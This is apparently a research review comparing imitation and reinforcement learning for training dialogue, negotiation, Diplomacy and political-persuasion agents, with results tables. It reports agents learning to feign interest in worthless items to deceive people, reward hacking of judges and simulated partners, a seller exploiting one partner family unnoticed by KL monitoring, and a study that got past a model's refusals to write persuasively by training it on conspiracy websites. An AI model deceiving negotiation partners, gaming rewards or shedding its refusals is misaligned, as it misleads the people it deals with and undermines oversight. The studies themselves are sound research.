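EPO's high scores also depend on both sides having the strategist. When only one GPT-4o speaker had the trained strategist, that speaker achieved less of its goal than its partner, especially in competitive scenarios. Liu and colleagues suggest that the partner could infer the strategy from the conversation and exploit it. In another case, one character kept repeating her position, and the other failed to achieve her goal. Self-play had apparently taught the strategist a way of finding agreements that works only with a cooperative partner.

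### PB-GRPO: comparing similar users

Partners also differ in what they want from a conversation, which complicates GRPO's comparisons. Yining, a simulated design student, says she is worn out by constantly being compared with other people. She wants someone to listen and will withdraw if she gets advice, but other partners with similar complaints want practical help. The model has to infer what each partner wants.

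Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in the Amazon study *PB-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 128 such characters with 32 kinds of hidden preference. Their method subtracts the average reward for each character, as GRPO does, but then divides by a standard deviation pooled over all characters with the same preference. If four conversations with Yining score 0.60, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.62, their standard deviation is only 0.007, so ordinary GRPO gives the best one an advantage of +1.4 for scoring 0.01 above average. If the pooled standard deviation is 0.2, PB-GRPO gives it an advantage of 0.05.

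On 100 new characters, PB-GRPO satisfied the hidden preference in 63.75% of conversations, compared with 54.63% for ordinary GRPO and 38.5% for REINFORCE++, which pools rewards across all characters. The ranking supports comparing similar conversations with each other, but the study doesn't include a behaviour-cloned model, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning works better than imitation. Claude Sonnet 4 also expanded the characters' profiles, played the users and judged the conversations, and no human checked its scores.

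### How much depends on the partner and the judge

Changing the partner can matter more than changing the training method. SocialRL's Qwen2.5-7B policy achieved 43.3% of its goals with an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B and 63.3% with GPT-5.5. This 20-point difference is four times SocialRL's average lead over cloning. That lead was largest, at 6.8 points, when the partner was Qwen3.5-35B, apparently the same model that had scored the turns in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe the policies as trained against the four test partners, so the results may not include an unfamiliar partner.

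The order of the methods also differs between studies. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran SOTOPIA with a small Qwen3.5 model as the partner and DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge. Across all tasks, a clone of a larger model scored 4.84 and a clone with further SDPO training scored 5.28, the reverse of their order in SocialRL's tests. The two clones learned from different data, which may explain part of the gap. The published Sotopia-RL model scored 4.79 and used 1,104 tokens per conversation, compared with 293 for the clone, but it started from an older Qwen model.

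Gong and colleagues' own method scored highest, at 5.61, with 281 tokens. A larger model proposes revisions to the student's replies, and the method tests them on a simulated partner. The larger model then uses the most promising revision to guide the student word by word, in situations the student's own replies created. This is close to DAgger, so a teacher that corrects the student's own conversations may provide much of the benefit of whole-conversation training.

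The evidence for judges is somewhat better. Three people rated 100 of SocialRL's conversations, and their ratings correlated at 0.93 with the judge's on goals and at 0.82 with the scores for individual turns. Asking for a quotation that proves agreement probably makes goals easier to judge consistently.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones on customer-service tasks. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but with 82% to 84% of users played by leading language models, which tend to be more cooperative and explicit than people. They then trained a simulator on human conversations and used it as the partner for reinforcement learning. The resulting agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine simulators they had not met in training. However, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that training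 with moderately demanding simulated users could produce an agent that was better at comforting people than training with the most demanding ones.

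## Negotiation and strategy games with countable scores

In a bargaining game, a program can count the points each player wins, so a model can't raise its score by impressing a judge, though it can still do so by exploiting its partner. Negotiators trained by reinforcement learning have usually won more points with the partners they practised with. With people and unfamiliar models, these gains have often shrunk or disappeared, mainly because more negotiations ended without a deal.

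### Dividing books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) is an early comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning in this setting. Two players see the same five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and have to agree how to divide them. Each player has private point values for the objects, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each. The values are set so that the players can't both score 10. When one player signals that they have a deal, each separately enters the division. Both score zero if their entries conflict or if they give up, which the game allows after ten turns.

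Crowd workers held 5,808 of these negotiations, covering 2,236 combinations of objects and values. A typical conversation lasted six or seven turns of about eight words each. People reached a deal 80% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

The clone was a set of small recurrent networks that learned English from these conversations alone. It learned to predict the words of both speakers, so it could also simulate how a conversation might continue.

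For reinforcement learning, one copy of the clone negotiated with another. The algorithm was REINFORCE, an early form of the policy gradient, which weights each word the learner produced by

γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

where r is the learner's final score, μ is the running average of its scores, T is the length of the conversation and γ is 0.95. If the average is 6 and the learner scores 9, its last word gets a weight of 3 and a word 20 places earlier gets about 1.1.

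Only one copy learned, and the other stayed frozen. When Lewis and colleagues updated both, the conversations drifted away from human language, as they later did in OMAR's self-play. A frozen partner doesn't pick up the learner's odd usage, but the learner's own language can still drift. The researchers therefore made one cloning update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement updates, an early example of using imitation to limit drift.

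The agent was also tested with planning. Before each turn, it wrote 10 candidate messages, simulated five complete continuations of each, and sent the message with the highest average score. Planning uses the reward during the conversation and needs no further training, so it also works with an agent trained only by behaviour cloning.

### Scores against the clone and against people

All the scores below are out of 10. Except in the last column, a failed deal counts as zero.

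| Agent | Against the clone | Against people | People's own score | Deals with people | Against people, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Clone with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

When Lewis and colleagues tested their agents in negotiations with people, reinforcement learning lowered the agent's score from the clone's 4.7 to 4.3, counting failed deals as zero under the game's rules. Adding planning to the reinforcement-learning agent raised its score only to about the clone's level. The clone with planning, which had never trained on rewards, scored highest. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the agents trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the clone, but this is true only if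 failed deals are excluded.

The agent that combined both methods outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2. But the two sides together earned 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 when people negotiated with the agent trained only by behaviour cloning. Differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance, but the fall in completed deals, from 76.5% with the cloned agent to 57.2% with the combined one, is harder to attribute to chance.

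### How the two kinds of agent failed

The clone accepted offers too readily. Lewis and colleagues point out that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so acceptance tends to be the more probable reply. Their way of choosing words probably made this worse, because it squared each word's probability and rescaled the results. Suppose 40% of people would begin their reply with "deal" and the other 60% would make a counter-offer, beginning with any of 12 words equally often. After squaring, "deal" has a weight of 0.16 and the 12 other words have a combined weight of 0.03, so the clone accepts 84% of the time, compared with 40% for the people it imitates.

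The rewarded agents were too stubborn. They often repeated the same demand in different words, which worked on the clone because it tended to give way, but people frequently preferred to walk away with nothing. Conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns for the agent that used both methods and 5.3 for the clone.

The agents also learned to feign interest in objects that were worth nothing to them. In one negotiation with a person, two hats were worth five points each to the agent and everything else was worth nothing. The agent first asked for everything except the ball, then gave up four books as if this were a concession. It scored 10 and the person scored 6. Nobody had programmed this tactic. Later work has tested more systematically whether rewards teach models to deceive.

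The agents also had a habit of beginning a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human conversations, such phrases usually came at the end, and the other speaker seldom kept bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to use the phrases to get the same effect without actually agreeing. This is a form of reward hacking that exploits a flaw in the simulated partner, since the points were counted correctly.

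### A fairer reward or a tougher partner

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, trace the learner's stubbornness to the frozen clone it practises with. About 80% of the clone's training conversations ended in a deal, so it learned to agree even to terrible terms. In one example, the clone gives up a hat and three balls, together worth 10 points to it, and keeps two books worth nothing to it. A learner that practises with such a partner has little chance to learn that an excessive demand can end the negotiation. When two of these learners met, each kept repeating what it wanted.

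The researchers tried changing the reward, using a formula from economics:

U = x − a · max(0, y − x) − b · max(0, x − y)

The agent's score is x and its partner's is y. A selfish agent has a and b both set to 0, so its reward is its own score. A fair agent has both set to 0.75, which penalises inequality in either direction. An 8–4 split in the fair agent's favour earns it a reward of 5, less than the 6 it would get from an even 6–6 split, while a selfish agent would get a higher reward from the 8–4 split.

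They also varied the training partner. Some agents practised with the clone, and others with an agent already trained on the selfish or the fair reward. Both sides scored zero if a conversation reached 20 utterances without a deal, so a learner that refused to compromise with a stubborn partner could end up with nothing. Each of the six resulting agents then negotiated with about 100 people.

| Reward | Training partner | Walk-aways | Agent's points | Person's points |
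|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Clone | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 |
| Fair | Clone | 5.2% | 5.99 | 5.72 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0% | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.2% | 5.80 | 5.59 |

Few people walked away from agents trained with the fair reward, whichever partner the agent had trained with. For agents trained with the selfish reward, practising against another selfish agent halved the walk-aways. Chawla and colleagues favour the agent trained this way because it and its human partners earned the most points together, an average of 12.09. It had apparently learned to look for divisions that suited both sides, since these earn the most points against a partner that refuses bad offers.

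The case for selfishness is weaker than the paper's title implies. The agents' own scores didn't differ significantly, and people were more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them better. None of the six agents was trained by behaviour cloning alone, so the experiment can't show whether any of these rewards improves on imitation with people.

The standard agent, trained with the selfish reward and the clone as partner, averaged 5.58 points here, compared with 4.3 in 2017, and its negotiations failed 20% of the time instead of 33%. It had trained on about four times as many simulated conversations, and the participants came from a different platform. Scores with people evidently depend on more than the training method, so methods need to be compared within one study.

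### Self-play from cooperation to competition

In *Deal or No Deal?* the players' interests partly conflict. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, changed how much they conflict by giving each player the reward

R = X + λY

where X is the player's own points and Y is the partner's. With λ = 0, the game is the original one. With λ = 1, both players want the highest total, and with λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss.

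In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played 500 games with each other, and the researchers then trained the model on only the conversations with above-average rewards.

Self-play helped least in the strictly competitive game, even though theory gives it the best guarantees in such games, where enough training can produce a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. It raised the model's average score with people from 0.8 to 4.9 out of 10 in the original game, and from 4.6 to 11.6 out of 19 in the cooperative one. In the strictly competitive game, the model got better at reaching agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4. Preliminary results suggested that it would routinely fail to reach agreements with people as well, so the researchers didn't run that test in full.

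Most of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules and finish the game, and there was little sign that the model had learned to bargain. Untrained GPT-3.5 often invented objects or contradicted what it had just agreed, and it completed only 13% of its deals with people in the original game. After training it completed 76.5%. When Liao and colleagues left out the failed games, the scores with people no longer rose over the rounds of training (the correlation was −0.04). Even at the end, only 49% of the original games with people, and 38% of the cooperative ones, produced a division that neither player could improve on without the other losing points.

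GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 with people after training on just 300 of the human negotiations from 2017, almost the same as after ten rounds of self-play. Combining imitation with self-play worked better than either method alone, but only if training stopped early. Two rounds of self-play after imitating the human negotiations raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. With demonstrations from GPT-4 instead, the score rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds and then fell to 3.6.

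The model's English stayed intelligible without any human conversations in the training mix. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for serious drift, and that a model already trained on a large amount of human text may drift less than the small networks of 2017. False or inconsistent messages also fell, from 27% to 6% in the original game. Rewarding a model for points therefore doesn't always teach it to mislead, at least when most of its earlier false statements were mistakes.

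### Diplomacy and human conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of 34 supply centres on a map. They all move at the same time, and they need allies to make much progress. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why self-play is not enough for a game like Diplomacy, even with unlimited computing power. Players can cooperate through many different conventions, but people use only a few of them. Copies of one model need only agree with each other, so they may settle on conventions that people don't use. Language is the clearest example, because agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

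DORA, an earlier agent trained by self-play without human data, reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with. In the seven-player game, it did very well with copies of itself but badly with six agents that played like people. Another self-play agent, from 2019, became stronger among agents of its own kind and weaker among imitators of human play. Starting DORA's training from a model cloned from human play helped, but Bakhtin and colleagues found that the resulting policies still departed from human conventions.

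Their solution keeps the clone involved whenever the agent chooses a move. The agent repeatedly simulates the current turn, with all seven players adjusting their choices, and gives each possible move a the probability

π(a) ∝ exp( [Q(a) + λ log τ(a)] / (κ + λ) )

where Q(a) is the move's average reward in the simulations so far, τ(a) is the probability that the human clone gives it, and κ is a number that shrinks as the simulations continue. Once κ is close to zero, this is the anchored optimum from the section on theory, with λ in place of β as the strength of the anchor.

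The agent models the other players with a range of λ values, so that some follow human habit closely and others calculate more, but it uses a low λ for its own move. It can therefore predict how people will play without having to copy their mistakes.

Earlier work with a single λ had shown that such planning could predict human moves at least as accurately as the clone did, while playing much better. In chess, Go and Diplomacy, plain clones tend to be weaker than the people they imitate, probably because people look ahead and a network that only copies their moves reproduces this imperfectly.

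Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agent, Diplodocus, in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI player and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

### Cicero's imitated messages

Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, played the full game, including messages. It combined a language model with a planning module anchored to human play, much as Diplodocus was. The planner chose a move for Cicero and a desired move for its partner. The language model, trained to imitate human players' messages, then wrote a message to suit that plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game.

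Cicero therefore used rewards to help determine what it tried to achieve and imitation to determine how it talked. This protects the model's language from drift, as EPO's separate strategist does, but it also means the language model can discover more effective wording only by chance. The league result doesn't show how much the messages contributed compared with the planning, so it is weak evidence that imitated language is good enough for persuasion.

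### When the clone holds out for more

Four studies in 2026 used rewards to train current language models to bargain, and all four tested them against other language models. Only *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for a clone, and these reverse the 2017 pattern. The clone held out for better terms, and reinforcement learning made it more willing to close a deal.

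In one study's game, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one product, and each has a secret limit. The surplus is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. They then used GRPO to train both models further in negotiations against GPT-4.1.

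The smaller model, as a buyer facing GPT-4.1, captured 22% of the surplus in completed deals before training, 41% after cloning and 20% after reinforcement learning. The larger model, as a seller, completed 97% of the possible deals before training, 49% after cloning and 99% after reinforcement learning. By most measures, the full procedure left the models within two percentage points of where they started.

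The difference from 2017 probably comes from the demonstrations. The 2017 crowd workers earned a few cents for dividing hats amicably and usually reached a deal, while DeepSeek-R1 had instructions that included negotiation strategies. The clone also learned something more general than particular prices. On the cheapest products, against a model it had not encountered in training, the smaller buyer's share rose from 1.8% to 31.5%, but further training with rewards removed this improvement.

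When no profitable deal was possible, the smaller model, acting as a seller against the unfamiliar opponent, still agreed to a deal in 0.25% of negotiations after cloning and in 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward, which favoured closing because it was based on the share of the surplus in a completed deal and gave nothing for walking away. It also gave a sensible refusal and a deal at a loss the same outcome score of zero.

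This explanation fits the larger seller well. Its clone took somewhere between 51% and 68% of the surplus when it made a deal, but it made one only about half the time, so it averaged 25% to 34% with failures counted as zero. After reinforcement learning, the seller looked softer but averaged about 40%, which made it the better negotiator by the measure the reward was meant to improve.

The smaller buyer's result is harder to explain. Its clone completed about 70% of its deals and so averaged 28% of the surplus. After reinforcement learning, it could not have averaged more than 20%, even if every negotiation had succeeded. A bias towards closing deals should not lower the average surplus, because the reward was based on it. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 reward points came from well-formed commands and consistent offers, which may have reduced the influence of price on training, but the experiment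 doesn't test this.

### Training against a partner that can refuse

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters against an untrained copy of the same model. Their software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit when the seller mistakenly accepted a loss. The reward was the buyer's share of the surplus for a deal, zero for no deal, and −1 for an offer above the buyer's budget.

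The buyer first learned to open with lower and lower offers. After about 12 rounds of training, its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away, and the average reward stopped rising. It then learned to open a little higher and make concessions. In the last half of training, its opening offers fell again, but about 90% of possible deals still went through. The 2017 agents stayed stubborn because their partner seldom refused, which gave them no reason to change.

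In one test, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product with a list price of $70. It opened at $10 and bought the product for $30, after saying it could go no higher. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered its whole budget.

The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4, using two different sellers.

| Buyer | Reward, usual seller | Deals, usual seller | Reward, GPT-5.4 as seller | Deals, GPT-5.4 as seller |
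|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained buyer | 0.77 | 92% | 0.41 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 92% | 0.18 | 91% |

Rewards fell by almost half for both the trained buyer and GPT-5.4 when they faced the unfamiliar seller, so most of the drop seems to come from the seller being a tougher negotiator. But the trained buyer also showed a sign of overfitting. It failed to reach a deal in a quarter of its negotiations with the new seller, whereas GPT-5.4 completed about as many deals with either one. The trained buyer's tactics still worked overall, unlike those of the 2017 agents. However, the comparison did not include a clone of a strong negotiator, so it cannot show whether the buyer needed rewards to learn those tactics.

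Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the later gains to persuasion, but they don't test the buyer without its messages. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen ran that test in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), using a similar game and a smaller Qwen model. Without messages, a trained buyer lost nearly all its price advantage. A trained seller kept its advantage but closed only 2.5% of its deals instead of 63%. Messages can therefore matter a good deal to the result, even when only the price is rewarded.

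### Gains that depend on the partner

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, examined more directly whether a trained seller's skill carries over to new buyers. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers against two OpenAI GPT models, then tested them against a newer GPT model and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The contracts had seven to ten terms, such as price and delivery. A seller could score up to 1, for its ideal contract, and lost 0.3 if the deal failed.

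Most of the trained sellers improved, although the smallest model gained almost nothing at the standard learning rate. A 12-billion-parameter version scored 0.60, compared with 0.53 before training and just over 0.50 for each of the two test models when they acted as sellers. The researchers also trained the smallest model at ten times the standard rate. Its average score rose by 0.05, but it scored 0.175 higher with the GPT buyer than with Claude, a gap at least twice as large as for any other version of that model. More than half of its turns began with "I appreciate", and nine in ten included a stray fragment of code. Testing only with GPT buyers, however many, would have hidden the problem.

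Measured by KL divergence, this seller had moved less from the original model than a larger seller that passed all the researchers' main checks. A developer who monitors only how close a policy stays to the original model could therefore miss that it has learned to exploit one family of partners.

The sellers also sometimes raised their scores mostly at the buyer's expense, rather than by finding better deals. At the standard learning rate, the buyer's losses accounted for about 90% of what the two largest sellers gained. At three times that rate, they accounted for about half, and the two sides together became better off. Rewarding only the seller's result can lead to either outcome, as Chawla and colleagues had found with their selfish agents.

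Even countable scores can be misleading if the partner is unrealistic. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one seller against an untrained buyer, and the average sale price rose above the most the buyer was supposed to pay. The seller earned a high reward partly because the buyer ignored its own limit.

They also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. It closed fewer deals than before, the prices favoured the seller, and the total gain to both sides fell by up to 14% of the available surplus, even though a KL penalty anchored the policy to the original model. In one example, the trained model's messages were almost the same bland pleasantries as before, but its offers had moved past the other side's limit. In Diplomacy, the anchor was a clone of human play, and it applied to the moves. Here the anchor was a model that had never learned to bargain well, so staying close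 to it kept the messages polite but gave the two players no shared standard for a reasonable price.

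## Experiments with human text, human listeners and human judges

Evidence from people favours different methods for different aims. Imitating human replies is better for training a model to respond like a person than optimising its replies to score well with a small judge model. In the largest persuasion experiment, imitating successful conversations had almost no benefit, but using a reward model that predicts how far a reply will shift the listener's opinion had a clear one. That experiment used the reward model only to choose between replies, so it doesn't show what further training on rewards would do.

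### Predicting what a person will say next

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce the next line of a conversation. They used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short conversations that people wrote to represent ordinary talk about work, school and leisure. They cut the training conversations at every turn to make 76,052 examples, each containing the conversation so far and the reply that the human author wrote next.

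The researchers compared behaviour cloning on human replies with reinforcement learning on scores from a judge model. The judge awarded up to one point for matching the human reply's meaning and intent, and up to one for including all the same information. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with 16 replies to each history. The researchers tried both methods with and without written reasoning before the reply.

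They then measured the average log-probability that each model assigned to human replies it had not trained on. They also showed two annotators 100 replies from each model, each next to the human reply with neither labelled, and asked which of the two was more appropriate. A win rate of 50% would mean the annotators had no overall preference.

| Training | Mean log-probability of the human reply | Win rate against the human reply |
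|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Imitation | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation, with reasoning as a hidden variable | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If these log-probabilities are averages per token, the clone typically gave each token of the human reply a probability of about 18%, and the model trained on the judge's scores gave it about 1%. The figure of −10.2 probably exaggerates the damage, because a model that has reasoned its way to one reply will give any other wording very little probability, even if its own reply is good. The win rates don't have this problem and are just as clear. The untrained model won more than a third of its comparisons, while the models trained on the judge's scores won none. The gap of 2.5 points between the two imitation methods could easily be due to chance, with only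 100 replies per model.

### What the judge rewarded

During training, the judge's score rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and about 1.8 with it. The models earned these scores with very long replies that kept confirming what the other speaker had said and asked needless questions. Some replies repeated recent turns word for word or listed several alternative answers in parentheses. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but other tricks then appeared.

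The scoring rule encourages this behaviour because it rewards a reply for containing the information in the human reply but apparently deducts little for anything extra. If a person might plausibly answer yes or no, a reply that includes both will contain whichever answer the person gave. Reasoning may have made the problem worse by letting the model think of more things to include.

The judge was also weak. It was an untrained copy of the same 3-billion-parameter model, which the researchers chose partly because its scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that would have cost too much to use in training. On 50 replies rated by people, Claude's scores correlated with theirs above 0.5 for meaning and information, but only at 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, so the researchers left intention and style out of the reward. The tricks worked less well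 on Claude, which suggests that training with a stronger judge would have produced better replies.

The very small penalty for moving away from the original model probably also hurt the judge-trained models, as did starting training from that model instead of from a clone. The win rate of zero is therefore a result for a weak judge with so little penalty, and a better-designed judge reward might do much better. The task also had no social goal. The judge checked only whether a reply matched the human one, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these models would comfort or persuade anybody.

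### A reward for useful reasoning

The method with the best results also uses reinforcement learning, but applies it to the reasoning. Let x be the history, y the human reply and z the reasoning, which nobody recorded. The probability of the reply is an average over all the reasoning that the model might write:

p(y | x) = E_z[ p(y | x, z) ]

Maximising the logarithm of this average directly is unstable, so Gandhi and colleagues maximise a quantity that can never exceed it:

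log p(y | x) ≥ E_z[ log p(y | x, z) ]

Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two lines of reasoning, and the human reply has a probability of 0.4 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The reply's true probability is 0.25, and the logarithm of that is −1.39. The lower bound is the average of the two separate logarithms, −0.92 and −2.30, which is −1.61.

The gradient of the bound has two parts:

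E_z[ ∇ log p(y | x, z) ] + E_z[ (log p(y | x, z) − b) ∇ log p(z | x) ]

The first part is ordinary cloning of the human reply, given the reasoning. The second is a policy gradient that rewards reasoning that makes the human reply more probable. If the baseline b is the average, −1.61, the first line of reasoning gets a weight of +0.69 and the second gets −0.69.

The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly compare imitation with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning worked well when the reward was the probability of what a person had written, and badly when it was a score from a small model. The policy can't raise the probability reward by adding words to its reply, because the text being scored is the human's.

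In one conversation, a child is ill and the mother speaks next. The human author has her decide to take the child to the doctor. The model with rewarded reasoning has her promise to call the doctor and stay at home. The plain clone has her say, "Maybe you should go to the doctor", which is an odd thing to tell a small child. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often reasoning helps.

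### Changing people's minds about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods for persuasion by measuring the opinions of human listeners. Across its three studies, 42,357 British adults took part 76,977 times in total. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average opinions afterwards.

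The second study, with 27,605 participations, tested two ways of making open models more persuasive. For behaviour cloning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first study. For the other method, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much the participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant received the one predicted to move their opinion most.

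Hackenburg and colleagues define the reward model in their glossary as a re-ranker that picks the best of several candidates. It never changed the persuading model's parameters, so the method is not reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested each method alone, both together, and neither, using Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters. The table shows the average effect of each method, in percentage points.

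| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |

Without either method, a conversation moved opinions by 7.3 points, so choosing replies increased the effect by almost a third. The two methods showed no sign of working better together than their separate effects would predict. For the smaller Llama model, choosing replies raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

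The gain was much smaller for commercial models, at 0.63 points on a base of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They couldn't fine-tune most of these models on the persuasive conversations, so there is no comparison with imitation.

Choosing the best of 12 replies keeps the system close to the original model, because it can make a reply at most 12 times as likely as before. If the original model writes a reply once in 10,000 attempts, that reply will appear at most 0.12% of the time, whatever its predicted persuasiveness. This limits reward hacking but also prevents the system from making much use of rare, effective replies. In the Sotopia-RL experiments, training with a reward model helped far more than using it to choose among a clone's replies. Training the persuader on predicted opinion change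 might therefore produce larger gains with people, but it might also exploit more of the reward model's mistakes.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small Llama model with PPO and GRPO to persuade a larger one. The smaller model became more persuasive, including with Mistral and Qwen listeners it had not trained with, though its gains remained below those of leading models. All the listeners were language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would respond the same way.

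### Why copying successful conversations added so little

One likely reason is that a single listener's change of opinion is poor evidence of how persuasive the conversation was. Suppose the persuasiveness of conversations has a standard deviation of 3 points, and differences between listeners have a standard deviation of 20. Only 9/(9 + 400), or about 2%, of the variance in opinion change comes from the conversation. If a developer keeps conversations in which the listener moved 30 points more than average, those conversations are on average only about 0.7 points more persuasive than the rest, so the clone mostly learns from conversations with people who were easy to persuade.

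A reward model can average out much of this variation over tens of thousands of listeners, and it can learn from failures as well as successes. Collecting more conversations wouldn't make the filter more accurate, because each would still have only one listener. The figures in this example are invented, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Imitating people has a further limit if the best human persuaders are worse than current models, because even a perfect clone of them would also be worse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. This limit didn't affect the cloned models in the political experiments, because they imitated language models.

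### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the factual claims the models made to participants, and had a version with web search rate the claims' accuracy. These ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Choosing replies with the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Imitation made the models more accurate, possibly because many of the conversations they copied came from GPT-4o, which is stronger than the smaller Llama.

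The reward depended only on opinion change, not on whether claims were true. But there is little evidence that the false claims persuaded people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points and persuasion didn't increase. Across all the experimental conditions, more false claims weren't associated with more persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The loss of accuracy therefore looks more like a side effect of making more claims than like a successful tactic.

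The researchers argue that these models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. This fits their comparison of prompts, where each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. But at that rate, the 1.15 extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained by choosing replies. The reward model may also have favoured more relevant claims or better phrasing, which counting claims would miss.

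### A smaller trial with a different result

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found a benefit from imitation but none from the preference training that followed. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read either neutral texts or arguments from one of four models on ten political issues. The arguments were tailored to each reader's age, politics and values.

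Three of the models were successive versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites, because the original model still refused requests to write more persuasively. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they trained it to prefer whichever of two arguments for the same claim had changed readers' opinions more. This last stage used a variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the two arguments instead of an ever larger one.

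| Text | Average change of opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy-trained model | 0.103 |
| After imitation of persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| After preference training as well | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Imitation increased the change of opinion by 73% over the conspiracy-trained model, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.006). Preference training added only 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.81), but the results are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the added change runs from −0.05 to +0.06, and the upper end is about three quarters of the effect of imitation.

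There are good reasons to expect little from this particular preference stage. Its pairs came from the same collection of arguments that the model had already imitated, so they added rankings but no new arguments. The learning rate was at most a tenth of the lowest rate the researchers tried for imitation, and they chose the training settings by using another model to judge the output's coherence, not its persuasiveness. It is also surprising that GPT-4 did not beat the neutral text, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that a written message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 6 points out of 100.

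The two trials also started from different models. The British experiments applied imitation to a model that already held ordinary conversations and argued as instructed, while Dalmiere and colleagues applied it to one that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website. Their result shows that imitating good arguments can help such a model, but it doesn't contradict the finding that imitation added little to a better one. Their participants also didn't talk with the models, so the trial can't show how either method affects a live exchange.

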